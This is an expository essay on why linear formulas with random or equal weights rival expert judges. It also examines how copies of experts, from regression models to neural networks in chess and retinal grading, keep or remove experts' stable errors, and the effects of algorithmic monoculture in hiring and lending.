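In 1972 Dawes quoted his own 1971 version of this argument and added, "I was wrong." The evidence for it came from comparing judges with models of those judges, and in that comparison any formula has the advantage of consistency, whatever its weights. Testing whether the judge's weights contribute to the gain requires comparing them with weights from another source, so Dawes had a research assistant pick some at random.

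### Formulas with random weights

The researchers scored every cue so that a higher value should go with a higher criterion, and standardised the cues so that all had the same spread. For each cue, the assistant drew a number from a normal distribution, ignored any minus sign and used the result as the weight. He built 10,000 such formulas for each task. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and Dawes restated it in 1979 with these validities (the first three columns are averages):

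| Task | Judges | Judge models | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

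On every task, random weights did at least as well as the judges, and equal weights beat the models of the judges. Only five of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none of the student judges did. In 1972 Dawes wrote that the success of models of judges "may" simply repeat the older finding that linear formulas beat people. He wrote "may" because he was not quite ready to give up the idea of distilling an expert's essence. By 1979 he had dropped the word, at least for these studies.

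The table contains less evidence than its number of rows suggests. Both groups of students judged the same 90 people, so the two rows on grades give only one test of random weights. The admissions committee's .19 comes from 23 applicants. Goldberg's study is the only one in which professionals judged a large sample, and in it the clinicians' models did slightly better than random weights.

The ellipses are an exception to Dawes's conclusion. Their three features were unrelated to one another, and the best weights for them were nearly equal. With such features, predictions from random positive weights correlate on average .87 with the best predictions, and .87 × .97 gives the .84 in the table. The judge model's .89 implies a correlation of .92 with the best predictions. The judge's weights were therefore better than random ones, as we might expect after the judge had learned the true value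 on every trial.

### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose a university predicts students' success from a test score and school grades. The two cues correlate .50 with each other. The test score correlates .50 with success and the grades correlate .40. If both cues are standardised and have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the validity of the weighted sum is

$$r = \frac{.50\,w_1 + .40\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2(.50)\,w_1w_2}}$$

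| Weight on test score | Weight on grades | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | .53 (the best possible) |
| 1 | 1 | .52 |
| 1 | 2 | .49 |
| 1 | 5 | .45 |
| 1 | −1 | .10 |

Reversing the best weights lowers validity by only .04. Applicants with high test scores tend to have high grades too, so a formula that gives grades too much weight still puts most applicants in nearly the right order. Dawes borrows the term *flat maximum* to describe how little validity changes as the weights move away from the best ones. Giving one cue the wrong sign lowers validity much more, because it subtracts what the two cues have in common, which accounts for most of their predictive value.

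Equal weights are also bound to predict better than the average random formula. Averaging the predictions of thousands of random formulas gives every cue about the same weight and cancels much of each formula's error, just as averaging the judgments of Goldberg's clinicians cancelled many of their individual errors.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) calculated the average loss from giving every cue an equal weight of .5 when the cues are unrelated and their true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75. His formula gives a loss of 1/96 of the criterion's variance per cue. The correct figure is twice that, because the average squared distance from .5 over this range is 1/48. Even so, the loss for three cues is only about 6% of the variance.

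### Personnel assessors against random weights

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tried random weights on 847 candidates for management positions at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates between 1980 and 1999, using interviews, tests and group exercises. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was the supervisor's rating of job performance.

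Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, applied them to every candidate in a sample, and repeated this 10,000 times. In a separate simulation, they drew new weights for each candidate.

| Validity | Financial firm (231 candidates) | Food retailer, 1980–88 (195) | Food retailer, 1989–99 (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors' overall rating | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
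| New random weights for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Simple sum of the ratings | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for everyone beat the assessors in 77% of the draws at the financial firm and in every draw at the food retailer. Yu and Kuncel conclude that applying weights consistently matters more than which weights are used.

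The formulas clearly outperformed the assessors at the retailer, but it is unclear why. Each assessor saw only about 9 to 14 candidates on average, too few to analyse separately, so Yu and Kuncel pooled them. Two perfectly consistent assessors could still have disagreed about the importance of leadership, or about how good a candidate must be to earn a high overall rating, and pooling makes such differences look like inconsistency. Also, if the companies used the overall ratings in hiring, few people with low ones would have later received performance ratings, which would reduce the assessors' measured validity more than the formulas'.

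If weights matter so little, an assessor whose priorities keep shifting should lose little validity. For seven standardised ratings that correlate .30 with one another, drawing new weights for every candidate lowers validity by only about 5% compared with a simple sum. The simulation with new weights for each candidate seems to show a loss of half, which is what we would expect if the ratings were not standardised. On a five-point scale with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a candidate who happens to draw large weights gets a high total even with mediocre ratings, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 50%.

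So shifting priorities are unlikely to explain why the judgments of the retailer's assessors had only about half the validity of a simple sum. More probably, the assessors' overall standards differed or drifted, or they responded to things that were not in the seven ratings and did not predict performance.

### What people still have to supply

The random formulas had weights of random size, but the signs of the weights were not random. If the assistant had also chosen the signs by tossing a coin, each formula would have been as likely as the same formula with every sign reversed, and the average validity would have been zero. The formulas' average validity therefore depended entirely on somebody knowing whether each cue was positively or negatively related to the outcome.

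Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. His example is chess, where a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at. Coding matters because a weighted sum needs each cue to consistently rise or consistently fall with the outcome. If both very low and very high body weight are dangerous, a risk score should include the distance from a healthy weight, because body weight itself would mislead.

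This defence often protects the profession more than the particular judge. The designers of the MMPI chose its scales, and Goldberg's clinicians only read the results. Libby's loan officers have a better claim, because they asked for the five financial ratios themselves. Even so, Dawes reports that one ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, while the officers averaged 74%. (If he picked that ratio after seeing how all five had done, the comparison flatters it.)

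Experts can also rely on the wrong predictors. The newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2020) describes a study by Prätor and Guéridon of a women's prison in Lower Saxony, where staff judged each prisoner's risk of reoffending. Both the judgments and later re-incarceration depended on drug addiction and misconduct in prison. But the staff also relied on length of imprisonment and support from family or friends, which did not predict re-incarceration. They made no clear use of age or previous convictions, which did predict it.

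### Wrong signs and conflicting cues

One wrong sign matters less when there are more cues. With the two cues in the university example, it reduced validity from .52 to .10. If ten equally weighted cues each correlate .30 with the criterion and with one another, their sum has a validity of .49. With one wrong sign, validity falls to .47, with three to .35, and with five to zero. A judge who misunderstands one cue in ten can therefore still have a good model, and so can an analyst who guesses the signs and gets most of them right.

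Conflicting cues are a bigger problem for equal weights. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that difficult choices usually involve a trade-off. A car buyer needs no help to reject any car that is both worse and more expensive than another on the list, and the cars left after that tend to be either good or cheap. In one set of eight cars, quality and low cost correlated at −.87.

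The next table shows how much this matters when the best weights are 2 and 1. Each entry is the correlation between a formula's predictions and those of the best formula.

| Weights | Cues correlate .50 | Cues uncorrelated | Cues correlate −.50 | Cues correlate −.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | .98 | .95 | .87 | .71 |
| 1 and 0 | .94 | .89 | .87 | .89 |
| 1 and 2 | .93 | .80 | .50 | .00 |

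When the two cues correlate at −.80, ignoring the less important one works better than weighting both equally, and reversing their weights makes the formula worthless. An expert who knows which cue matters more can therefore improve on random weights.

McClelland's argument applies most directly to picking a single option. A university that admits 100 of 1,000 applicants has to rank many whose grades and test scores are both high or both low, and equal weights do that well. Near the cut-off, however, applicants with high grades often have low test scores and vice versa, so who gets in depends on the weights. A formula's validity across all applicants is a poor guide to how well it ranks the applicants near the cut-off.

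Dawes supports simple addition with a case that has the same difficulty. In 1974 Denver was debating which bullet its police should use. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet ought to do and had ballistics experts rate the available ones on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The city adopted a bullet that stopped people better than the old one and was less likely to injure them. But McClelland reports that stopping power and safety correlated −.98 across the bullets, so different weights could easily have led to a different choice. The equal weights were a compromise between people with different values, so the case doesn't show that the weights were unimportant.

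### Images and text

An analyst cannot try random positive weights on the pixels of an X-ray, because no pixel's weight has a sign that is correct for every patient. A bright spot in the same place may be bone in one patient and a tumour in another. Words in a medical letter have the same problem, since "cancer" may follow "no sign of". Somebody has to turn the image or letter into cues before an analyst can add them up. The pathologists in Einhorn's study did this by rating nine features of each biopsy slide.

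A neural network that learns to copy a radiologist directly from X-rays has to find its own cues. It may learn from her labels both what to look for and how to weigh it, so if the copy beats her, the flat maximum is not enough to explain the result. Some of the gain may also come from earlier training, because engineers often train such a network on other images first. To separate the effect of her labels from that of the earlier training, they could train the same network on a medical student's labels for the same X-rays. If that copy did just as well, the radiologist's labels would have added little beyond what a beginner knows.

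### What a successful model says about the judge

When a judge model with positive validity beats its judge, we learn that she lost more by departing from her weights than she gained. We don't learn that the weights were good. The prison staff's indices imply a validity of about .30 for a model of their judgments, compared with .27 for the judgments themselves, although that model would have made little use of previous convictions. (Prätor and Guéridon could not link judgments to individual staff members, so this is a model of the group.)

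High matching can be misleading for the same reason. Based on Dawes's table, random weights with the right signs have a matching of about .65, and equal weights about .74. The typical clinician in Goldberg's study had a matching of .68, which is therefore weak evidence that the clinician understood the test.

A better test of a judge's weights is to compare her model with an equally weighted sum of the same cues. The model of one of Goldberg's clinicians had a validity of .43, against .34 for equal weights. But the best of 29 random formulas would beat the average one too, and we can't say how much of that clinician's success was luck without knowing how widely the random formulas varied. In *Testing the value of expert insight (2022)*, models of personnel assessors beat the assessors in every organisation studied, but so did simple sums, and the assessors' weights did not match the best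 weights in any organisation.

An analyst without outcome data can't run this test, but can still check whether the judge model and the equally weighted sum rank new cases differently. If the rankings hardly differ, the analyst can use the simple sum instead of the judge model. If they differ a lot, the analyst should ask the judge why she weights some cues so much more than others, since her reasons may be the only available evidence about which formula to trust.

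## Stable errors that a faithful copy keeps

An analyst who asks a judge to explain her weights will catch some of her mistakes, but a copy will repeat the rest in every case it handles. How much this matters depends on how large her repeated errors are compared with her lapses. We can compare the two by squaring each error and averaging over many cases, because the average squares of unrelated errors add up.

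Suppose that experts estimate how many days patients will stay in hospital, and that each estimate is made up as follows:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true stay} + \text{level bias} + \text{stable idiosyncratic error} + \text{occasion noise}$$

Across experts, level bias has a variance of 16, so a typical expert's estimates run about 4 days too high or too low. Stable idiosyncratic error has a variance of 9, and occasion noise 25. If a hospital picks an expert at random, the expected squared error is 16 + 9 + 25 = 50, or a typical miss of about 7 days.

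A perfect copy of this expert gives her average estimate if she could judge the same file many times. It has no occasion noise, so its expected squared error is 25, which means a typical error of about 5 days. Averaging the estimates of ten independent experts divides all three variances by ten, because their errors partly cancel. The expected squared error is then 5, which means a typical error of about 2 days.

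| Source of the estimate | Level bias | Stable idiosyncratic error | Occasion noise | Total | Total if the whole profession is 5 days too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 16 | 9 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Average of ten estimates by that expert | 16 | 9 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| Perfect copy of that expert | 16 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Average of ten experts | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 5 | 30 |
| Perfect copy of the ten experts' average | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 27.5 |

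With these numbers, a perfect copy of one expert is as accurate as the average of two experts, since 50 ÷ 2 is also 25. If occasion noise were three times as large, the copy would be as accurate as the average of four.

The copy's squared error of 25 is also an average over all the experts the hospital might have picked. About one expert in twenty has a level bias of 8 days or more. A copy of such an expert has a squared error of at least 64 + 9 = 73, which is higher than that of a typical expert working without a model. The copy is still more accurate than the expert it imitates, but the hospital would have done better to choose a different expert.

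The last column adds a shared error. If everyone in the profession estimates 5 days too many, the squared error in every row rises by 25. Neither copying nor averaging removes this error, so even a panel of a thousand experts would have a squared error of about 25.

Cronbach and Gleser warned about shared error in 1965, in the passage that Goldberg quotes. They wrote that fitting a model's weights to several judges corrects for the judges' individual oddities but not for "common misconceptions" about the information.

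### What correlations leave out

Most of the evidence on copying experts comes from lens-model studies, which measure accuracy by correlation. Correlation ignores level bias, so these studies understate how much error a copy keeps. Suppose the true stays in the hospital example have a standard deviation of 10 days. The correlation with the true stays is then .86 for one expert's estimates, .96 for the perfect copy's, and .98 for the average of ten experts. By correlation, the copy is nearly as accurate as the ten-expert average, but its squared error is five times as large.

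In Goldberg's study of psychosis, level bias could not appear even in the raw ratings, because the clinicians had to place a fixed share of patients on each step of the scale. A clinician who saw psychosis often gave as many high ratings as one who rarely saw it. Goldberg points out that this kept the clinicians' different assumptions about how common psychosis is from affecting his results. Fixed shares are reasonable for testing how well clinicians rank patients, but a hospital also has to decide where on the scale to start treating someone as psychotic.

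The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1988 how to restore what the correlation leaves out. He measured a forecaster's skill against someone who knows the average outcome and predicts it every time. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts no better than the average have a skill of 0, and worse ones have negative skill. If μ stands for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and $r$ for validity, then

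$$1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\sigma_e^2} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_e}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_s - \mu_e}{\sigma_e}\right)^2$$

As before, *s* refers to the judgments and *e* to the criterion. The middle term penalises errors of scale, which forecasters call conditional bias. It is zero when the spread of the judgments is $r$ times the spread of the outcomes. A judge with a validity of .50 should therefore spread her estimates half as widely as the patients' true stays. If she spreads them more widely, she loses skill even though she ranks the patients just as well. The final term penalises level bias.

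Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*, combined this formula with an expanded lens model. Their seven components are the two biases and five parts of the correlation: how predictable the environment is, how faithfully the information system represents it, how well the forecaster's rule matches it, how reliably the forecaster acquires information, and how reliably the forecaster processes that information.

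A judge model fitted by regression affects the two biases differently. Its predictions have the same mean as the judge's ratings, so it keeps her level bias in full. But they vary only $R_s$ times as much as her ratings, so it makes overly extreme estimates less extreme. For example, a judge with the average values from Karelaia and Hogarth's review has a validity of .55, her model has a validity of .64, and $R_s$ is .80. We also assume that her estimates vary as much as the outcomes do.

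| Level bias, in standard deviations of the outcome | Judge's skill | Judge model's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .10 | .38 |
| 0.5 | −.15 | .13 |
| 1 | −.90 | −.62 |

The model improves on the judge by .28 in every row, which is more than you would expect from the correlations, because it also corrects some of her overboldness. Yet in the last row it is far less accurate than predicting the average stay for every patient, even though its validity is still .64.

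Level bias, at least, can be fixed with little data. If the hospital finds out how long ten typical patients stayed, it can subtract the copy's average error on those ten from all the copy's later estimates. This removes both the expert's own level bias and the profession's 5 extra days. The expected squared error falls from 50 to about 10, of which 9 is stable idiosyncratic error and 0.9 comes from estimating the average error from only ten patients. Ten outcomes are enough for this correction, though far too few to fit an outcome model with many cues.

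### The mistakes of individual chess players

Errors on particular kinds of cases are harder to find than level bias, and people may not repeat them regularly enough for a copy to learn them. Chess is a good place to check this because programs much stronger than any human can grade every move, and keen online players leave records of tens of thousands of games.

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues started with Maia, a neural network that predicts what a typical player of a given strength will do. They trained a separate copy further on the games of each of 400 amateur players. They tested each personalised model on games they had held back, ignoring the opening moves. It predicted its player's moves correctly 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best general version of Maia. For the players with the most games, accuracy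 rose from 53% to 58%. The personalised models were better at predicting moves of every quality, from the best to serious blunders.

The researchers also tested all 400 models on 100 games by one player to see which model predicted the moves best. It was that player's own model 98.3% of the time. When they repeated the test using only blunders, meaning moves that reduced the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, the figure was 98.9%.

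These results establish that some errors are both personal and stable, because the models could not have distinguished one player's blunders from another's if blunders were only lapses, or only mistakes that everyone of that strength makes.

Being able to recognise a player from their moves doesn't establish that most of their errors are stable. Small habits could make a player almost perfectly recognisable over many moves, even if most of their mistakes were lapses. Over 1,000 moves, luck typically changes a model's accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, so an advantage of 5 points stands out clearly.

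Part of the success also comes from openings, in which players meet the same positions repeatedly. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues used only moves after the first 30 (counting both players' moves), almost every position was new, and the models still identified the right player 55% of the time, compared with the 0.25% expected from guessing. But the test on blunders included the openings, so some of those blunders may be the same bad opening move that a player repeats across games.

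An analyst could use the repeated openings to measure directly how stable a player's errors are. If a player reaches the same position fifty times, the analyst can see how often they make the same mistake and how often they make a different one. After allowing for the player's improvement over time, the analyst could separate habits from lapses, much as researchers do by showing a clinician the same file twice.

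Learning these habits took a lot of data. With 1,000 games per player, the personalised models were less accurate than Maia, and they were more accurate only for the group with 5,000 games each. Goldberg's regressions needed fewer than a hundred ratings per clinician, but they had only eleven weights to estimate.

### Combining copies of many doctors

If experts' errors are stable but differ from one expert to another, an analyst can copy several experts and let the copies' errors cancel. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Who Said What* with doctors who grade retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form).

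Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed 55.4% of the time. When one doctor graded a photograph twice, the two grades matched 70.7% of the time. If lapses caused all the disagreement, doctors would agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves. The 15-point gap suggests that they also differ in stable ways, such as how much damage they require before giving a higher grade.

The training data contained 126,522 photographs, and most doctors had graded only a small fraction of them. The usual approach is to train a network on the average opinion of whichever doctors graded each photograph. Guan and colleagues instead gave their network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and one more for all the others combined. The outputs share the same analysis of the image, so each has to learn only how its doctor turns that analysis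 into a grade. For a new photograph, the network predicts all 31 grades and averages them.

They tested the methods on 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had graded, discussing any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| Method | Photographs graded wrongly |
|---|---|
| Predict the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
| Predict each doctor's opinion, then average equally | 21.86% |
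| Predict each doctor's opinion, then take a weighted average | 20.58% |

The weighted method made about a seventh fewer errors than the usual one. It resembles Goldberg's composite judge, but Goldberg needed all 29 clinicians to rate every patient, whereas the network predicts what doctors who didn't give an opinion would have said.

The weights come from the doctors' own grades, not from the specialists' consensus. For each training photograph, the network combines the models of doctors who did *not* grade it to predict the grades it received. A doctor's model gains weight when it helps predict colleagues' grades. This is a good way to reduce the influence of careless or eccentric doctors, but it can't correct a shared error. If most doctors overlook an early sign of disease, the model of the one doctor who notices it will tend to lose weight.

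The same researchers showed how little random errors matter by corrupting the labels on a set of handwritten digits. A network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. When they changed half of the labels to a random wrong digit, the error rate rose to only 2.29%, and when they changed 80%, it rose to only 8.23%. The network could still learn because the wrong labels were spread over nine digits, which left the right label as the most common one for each shape.

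A teacher who labeled every 4 as a 9 and made no other mistakes would be right about 90% of the time. A network that learned those labels perfectly would also misread every 4, or about 10% of all digits. It would do worse than the network whose teacher was wrong 80% of the time.

### One copy in place of many judges

A copy is easy to duplicate, so one expert's errors can spread to many institutions. Suppose ten hospitals each employ a different expert to estimate lengths of stay, and then all switch to a copy of one of them. Each hospital's expected squared error falls from 50 to 25. But a health ministry that adds up the hospitals' estimates to plan the country's beds gets a less accurate total. With ten experts, the level biases partly cancel, and the expected square of the average error over a very large number of patients is 1.6. With one copy, it is 16.

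When many institutions copy the same expert, one mistake can shut a person out of all of them. Suppose each bank in a town has its own loan officer, who wrongly refuses 10% of sound borrowers, and the officers' mistakes are independent. A sound borrower who tries three banks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being refused by all three. If the banks all use a copy of one officer, the chance is 1 in 10. The error rate per application is still 10%, but the banks now wrongly refuse the same people. Reapplying to the same bank won't help either, because a copy that always gives the officer's most likely answer can turn a slight tendency to refuse a borrower into refusal every time.

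Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that such mistakes are morally wrong because of their scale. They think that if one hiring manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, the rule is silly but doesn't wrong the people it excludes, because employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue the employer's interests efficiently. But if the same rule shuts someone out of much of the job market, the harm is serious enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks.

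Buying from competing vendors may not solve the problem, because two firms that train different networks on one expert's decisions could still reject many of the same people by mistake. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that bad outcomes reliably became more concentrated on the same people when systems shared training data. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for social groups. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose network) and depended on how developers adapted it.

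Sharing a system can also make decisions worse on average, even if the system is more accurate than each judge it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the shared algorithm to their own recruiters, although together they would hire better people without it.

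In an invented example, one of three candidates is good and the other two are equally poor. A firm's own recruiter ranks the good candidate first 40% of the time, second 30% and third 30%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 45%, 26% and 29%. Each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate is then:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 36.5% | 35.1% |
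| This firm uses the algorithm | 39.9% | 35.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35.5% chance of hiring the good candidate, down from 36.5% when both used recruiters. The chance that either firm hires this person falls from 73% to 71%. If the shared algorithm ranks the good candidate last, neither firm will hire them, whereas a second recruiter would assess the remaining candidates independently.

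A much better algorithm would make up for this. If it ranked the good candidate first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time, there would be an 80% chance that one of the firms hired them. But a copy of an experienced professional is more likely to be only slightly better than the professional. The two recent reviews put the average gain in validity for models of experts at only .01 and .03, though models of judges in general gained more. The loss in the example is also small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the possible loss in another model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

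In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the outcomes of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play computer games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The vendor trains models to recognise people who play like the employer's current staff, so the models reflect an employer's past choices but are not copies of one recruiter.

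Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, about 3% would have been. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is also more than chance would produce.

This doesn't prove that the models were repeating mistakes, because some applicants may have been less suitable for all of the jobs. Good recruiters working separately would then also have rejected many of the same people. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues use an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms. Rejections there overlapped about as much as would be expected by chance. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to reject the same ones.

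The vendor stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, which is worrying however good the models are. If someone plays badly because of a headache, that result affects their applications to every employer that uses the vendor during that time. Separate tests would limit the effect of a bad day to one application, but reusing the results turns it into a stable error that lasts most of a year.

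When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Equal treatment and second opinions

Uniform decisions also have the advantage of treating people equally. In Manchanda and colleagues' study of Texas magistrates, two magistrates reached the same result in similar cases only about 55% of the time, so a defendant's freedom could depend on who was on duty. If all the magistrates used the same copy, defendants with the same recorded facts would get the same result. Many people would consider that fairer even if the copy made just as many mistakes.

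Creel and Hellman think equal treatment has little moral weight of its own here. A rule can treat like cases alike while getting all of them wrong. If a rule treats two equally good applicants differently, Creel and Hellman see this as a sign that it serves the employer's purpose badly, which they think does not wrong the applicant.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared algorithms on other grounds. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. A candidate who narrowly misses the first job is at the top of the list for the next. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all decisions come from one ranking.

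The argument about fixed numbers holds for jobs but not for loans or medicine. A bank that wrongly refuses one borrower does not have to lend to another, and a missed diagnosis does not help another patient get a correct one. Patients also rely on second opinions to catch mistakes. If two doctors each miss a disease 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it in 4% of cases. If the second opinion comes from a copy that makes the same mistakes as the first doctor, both will miss it in 20% of cases.

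Hedden and Raghavan take this loss of independent information more seriously than the worry about exclusion. They propose combining many different algorithms into one ensemble that everyone uses, though they are unsure whether firms could do this in practice. It is clearly feasible with copies of experts, since Guan and colleagues put 31 sets of opinions into a single network. In the hospital example, averaging ten perfect copies gives an expected squared error of 2.5, and every hospital would still give the same patient the same estimate.

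Creel and Hellman prefer to keep several systems of similar accuracy and pick one at random for each decision, so that no single system can exclude someone everywhere. With the ten hospital copies, random selection would give an expected squared error of 25, ten times that of their average. It gives a misjudged person another chance, but averaging makes the misjudgment less likely. Averaging is therefore usually the better choice when experts' errors are mostly their own. When the whole profession makes the same error, all ten copies repeat it, and neither method helps the people affected.

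## Copying how an expert chooses versus taking the expert's most likely choice

The choice between random selection and a fixed rule also arises with a single copy of an expert, because a cloned network gives each possible action a probability. Suppose a doctor sends home 60% of the patients with a certain set of symptoms, admits 30% and orders a scan for 10%. A well-trained network will learn those probabilities. The hospital can then have the network pick actions at random in those proportions, which copies how the doctor chooses, or always take the most likely action, which sends every such patient home.

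A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how strongly the system favours the likeliest action. The system raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

| Temperature | Send home | Admit | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
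| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the doctor's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the system takes the most likely action every time, which engineers call *greedy* play.

### Why sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a copy can outperform the people it learned from. They assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to match the experts' probabilities exactly. They also assume that each of $k$ experts supplies an equal share of the decisions in every kind of situation, so the network learns the average of their probabilities. If each action has a score for how good it is, a random pick has an expected score equal to the sum of each probability times its score. The copy's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores:

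$$R_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \le \max_i R_i$$

A copy that samples at temperature 1 never beats its best demonstrator, because its expected score is an average of the demonstrators' scores, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it (Proposition 1 of the paper). A copy of a single expert performs exactly as well as she does, because it reproduces her lapses as well as her skill.

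Lowering the temperature can remove the lapses, much as fitting a regression does. Suppose an expert has ten possible actions and knows the best one, but half the time she is distracted and picks one of the ten at random. She then chooses the best action 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A copy that always takes her most likely action is right every time. Proposition 3 proves this for any expert whose errors are uniformly random, however common they are, as long as she isn't always guessing. Even if she picked at random 90% of the time, she would choose the best action 19% of the time and each of the others 9%.

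### When the likeliest choice is wrong

Most experts make more errors on some options and cases than on others. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to admit two kinds of patients, and she is right 70% of the time about the first kind and 40% of the time about the second. Because she has only two options, a greedy copy, which always takes her most likely choice, is right about every patient of the first kind and wrong about every patient of the second.

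If $w$ is the share of patients of the first kind, the doctor's overall accuracy is $.70w + .40(1-w)$ and the greedy copy's accuracy is $w$. The two are equal when $w$ is 4/7, or about 57%.

| Share of the first kind | Doctor, or a copy at temperature 1 | Copy at temperature 0.5 | Greedy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 74% | 80% |
| 57% | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| 50% | 55% | 58% | 50% |
| 30% | 49% | 47% | 30% |

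Always taking the doctor's most likely choice removes her occasional errors on one kind of patient but makes her usual error on the other kind happen every time. When the two kinds are equally common, a temperature of 0.5 does better than either copying how she chooses or always taking her most likely choice. She favours the right answer on the first kind more strongly than she favours the wrong answer on the second, so moderate sharpening helps more than it hurts. But the hospital would need outcome data to know that 0.5 was a good setting.

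A greedy copy is right when the expert picks the right answer more often than any single wrong one. With more than two options, this can happen even if the expert is right only 40% of the time. If a doctor recognises a rare disease 40% of the time and mistakes it for the same common disease the other 60%, a greedy copy will never diagnose it. If her errors are split evenly among three other diseases, she picks each one 20% of the time, and the greedy copy will always diagnose the rare disease correctly.

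A success rate of 40% may also reflect knowledge that the network lacks. If the doctor is reliably right about patients who tell her something important that isn't in their files, a greedy copy will get those patients wrong too, because their files look like all the others.

### Chess players and their greedy copies

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess. They trained small networks to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time, using a Lichess database of about a billion games. Three networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The networks received no board positions, rules or player ratings. The researchers rated each network from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

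At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives a rating nearer 1450 for the network capped at 1000. This is a large improvement, since a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% against them. These two networks exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the network capped at 1500 never did.

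To find where the gain came from, the researchers analysed 100 games by the network capped at 1000, using Stockfish to estimate the network's chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and the network chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time instead of 23%. The gain was concentrated in a fairly small number of positions, as we would expect if weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

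These results don't test Proposition 3, because each network learned from a great many players. A network's most likely move is in effect the winner of a vote among those players. If one beginner habitually leaves a knight undefended and another brings out the queen too early, most of the others will avoid each mistake, so neither will be the network's top choice. Pooling can therefore remove stable idiosyncratic errors as well as lapses. A greedy copy of one player would remove only the lapses, and many of a player's blunders are stable enough for personalised chess models to predict.

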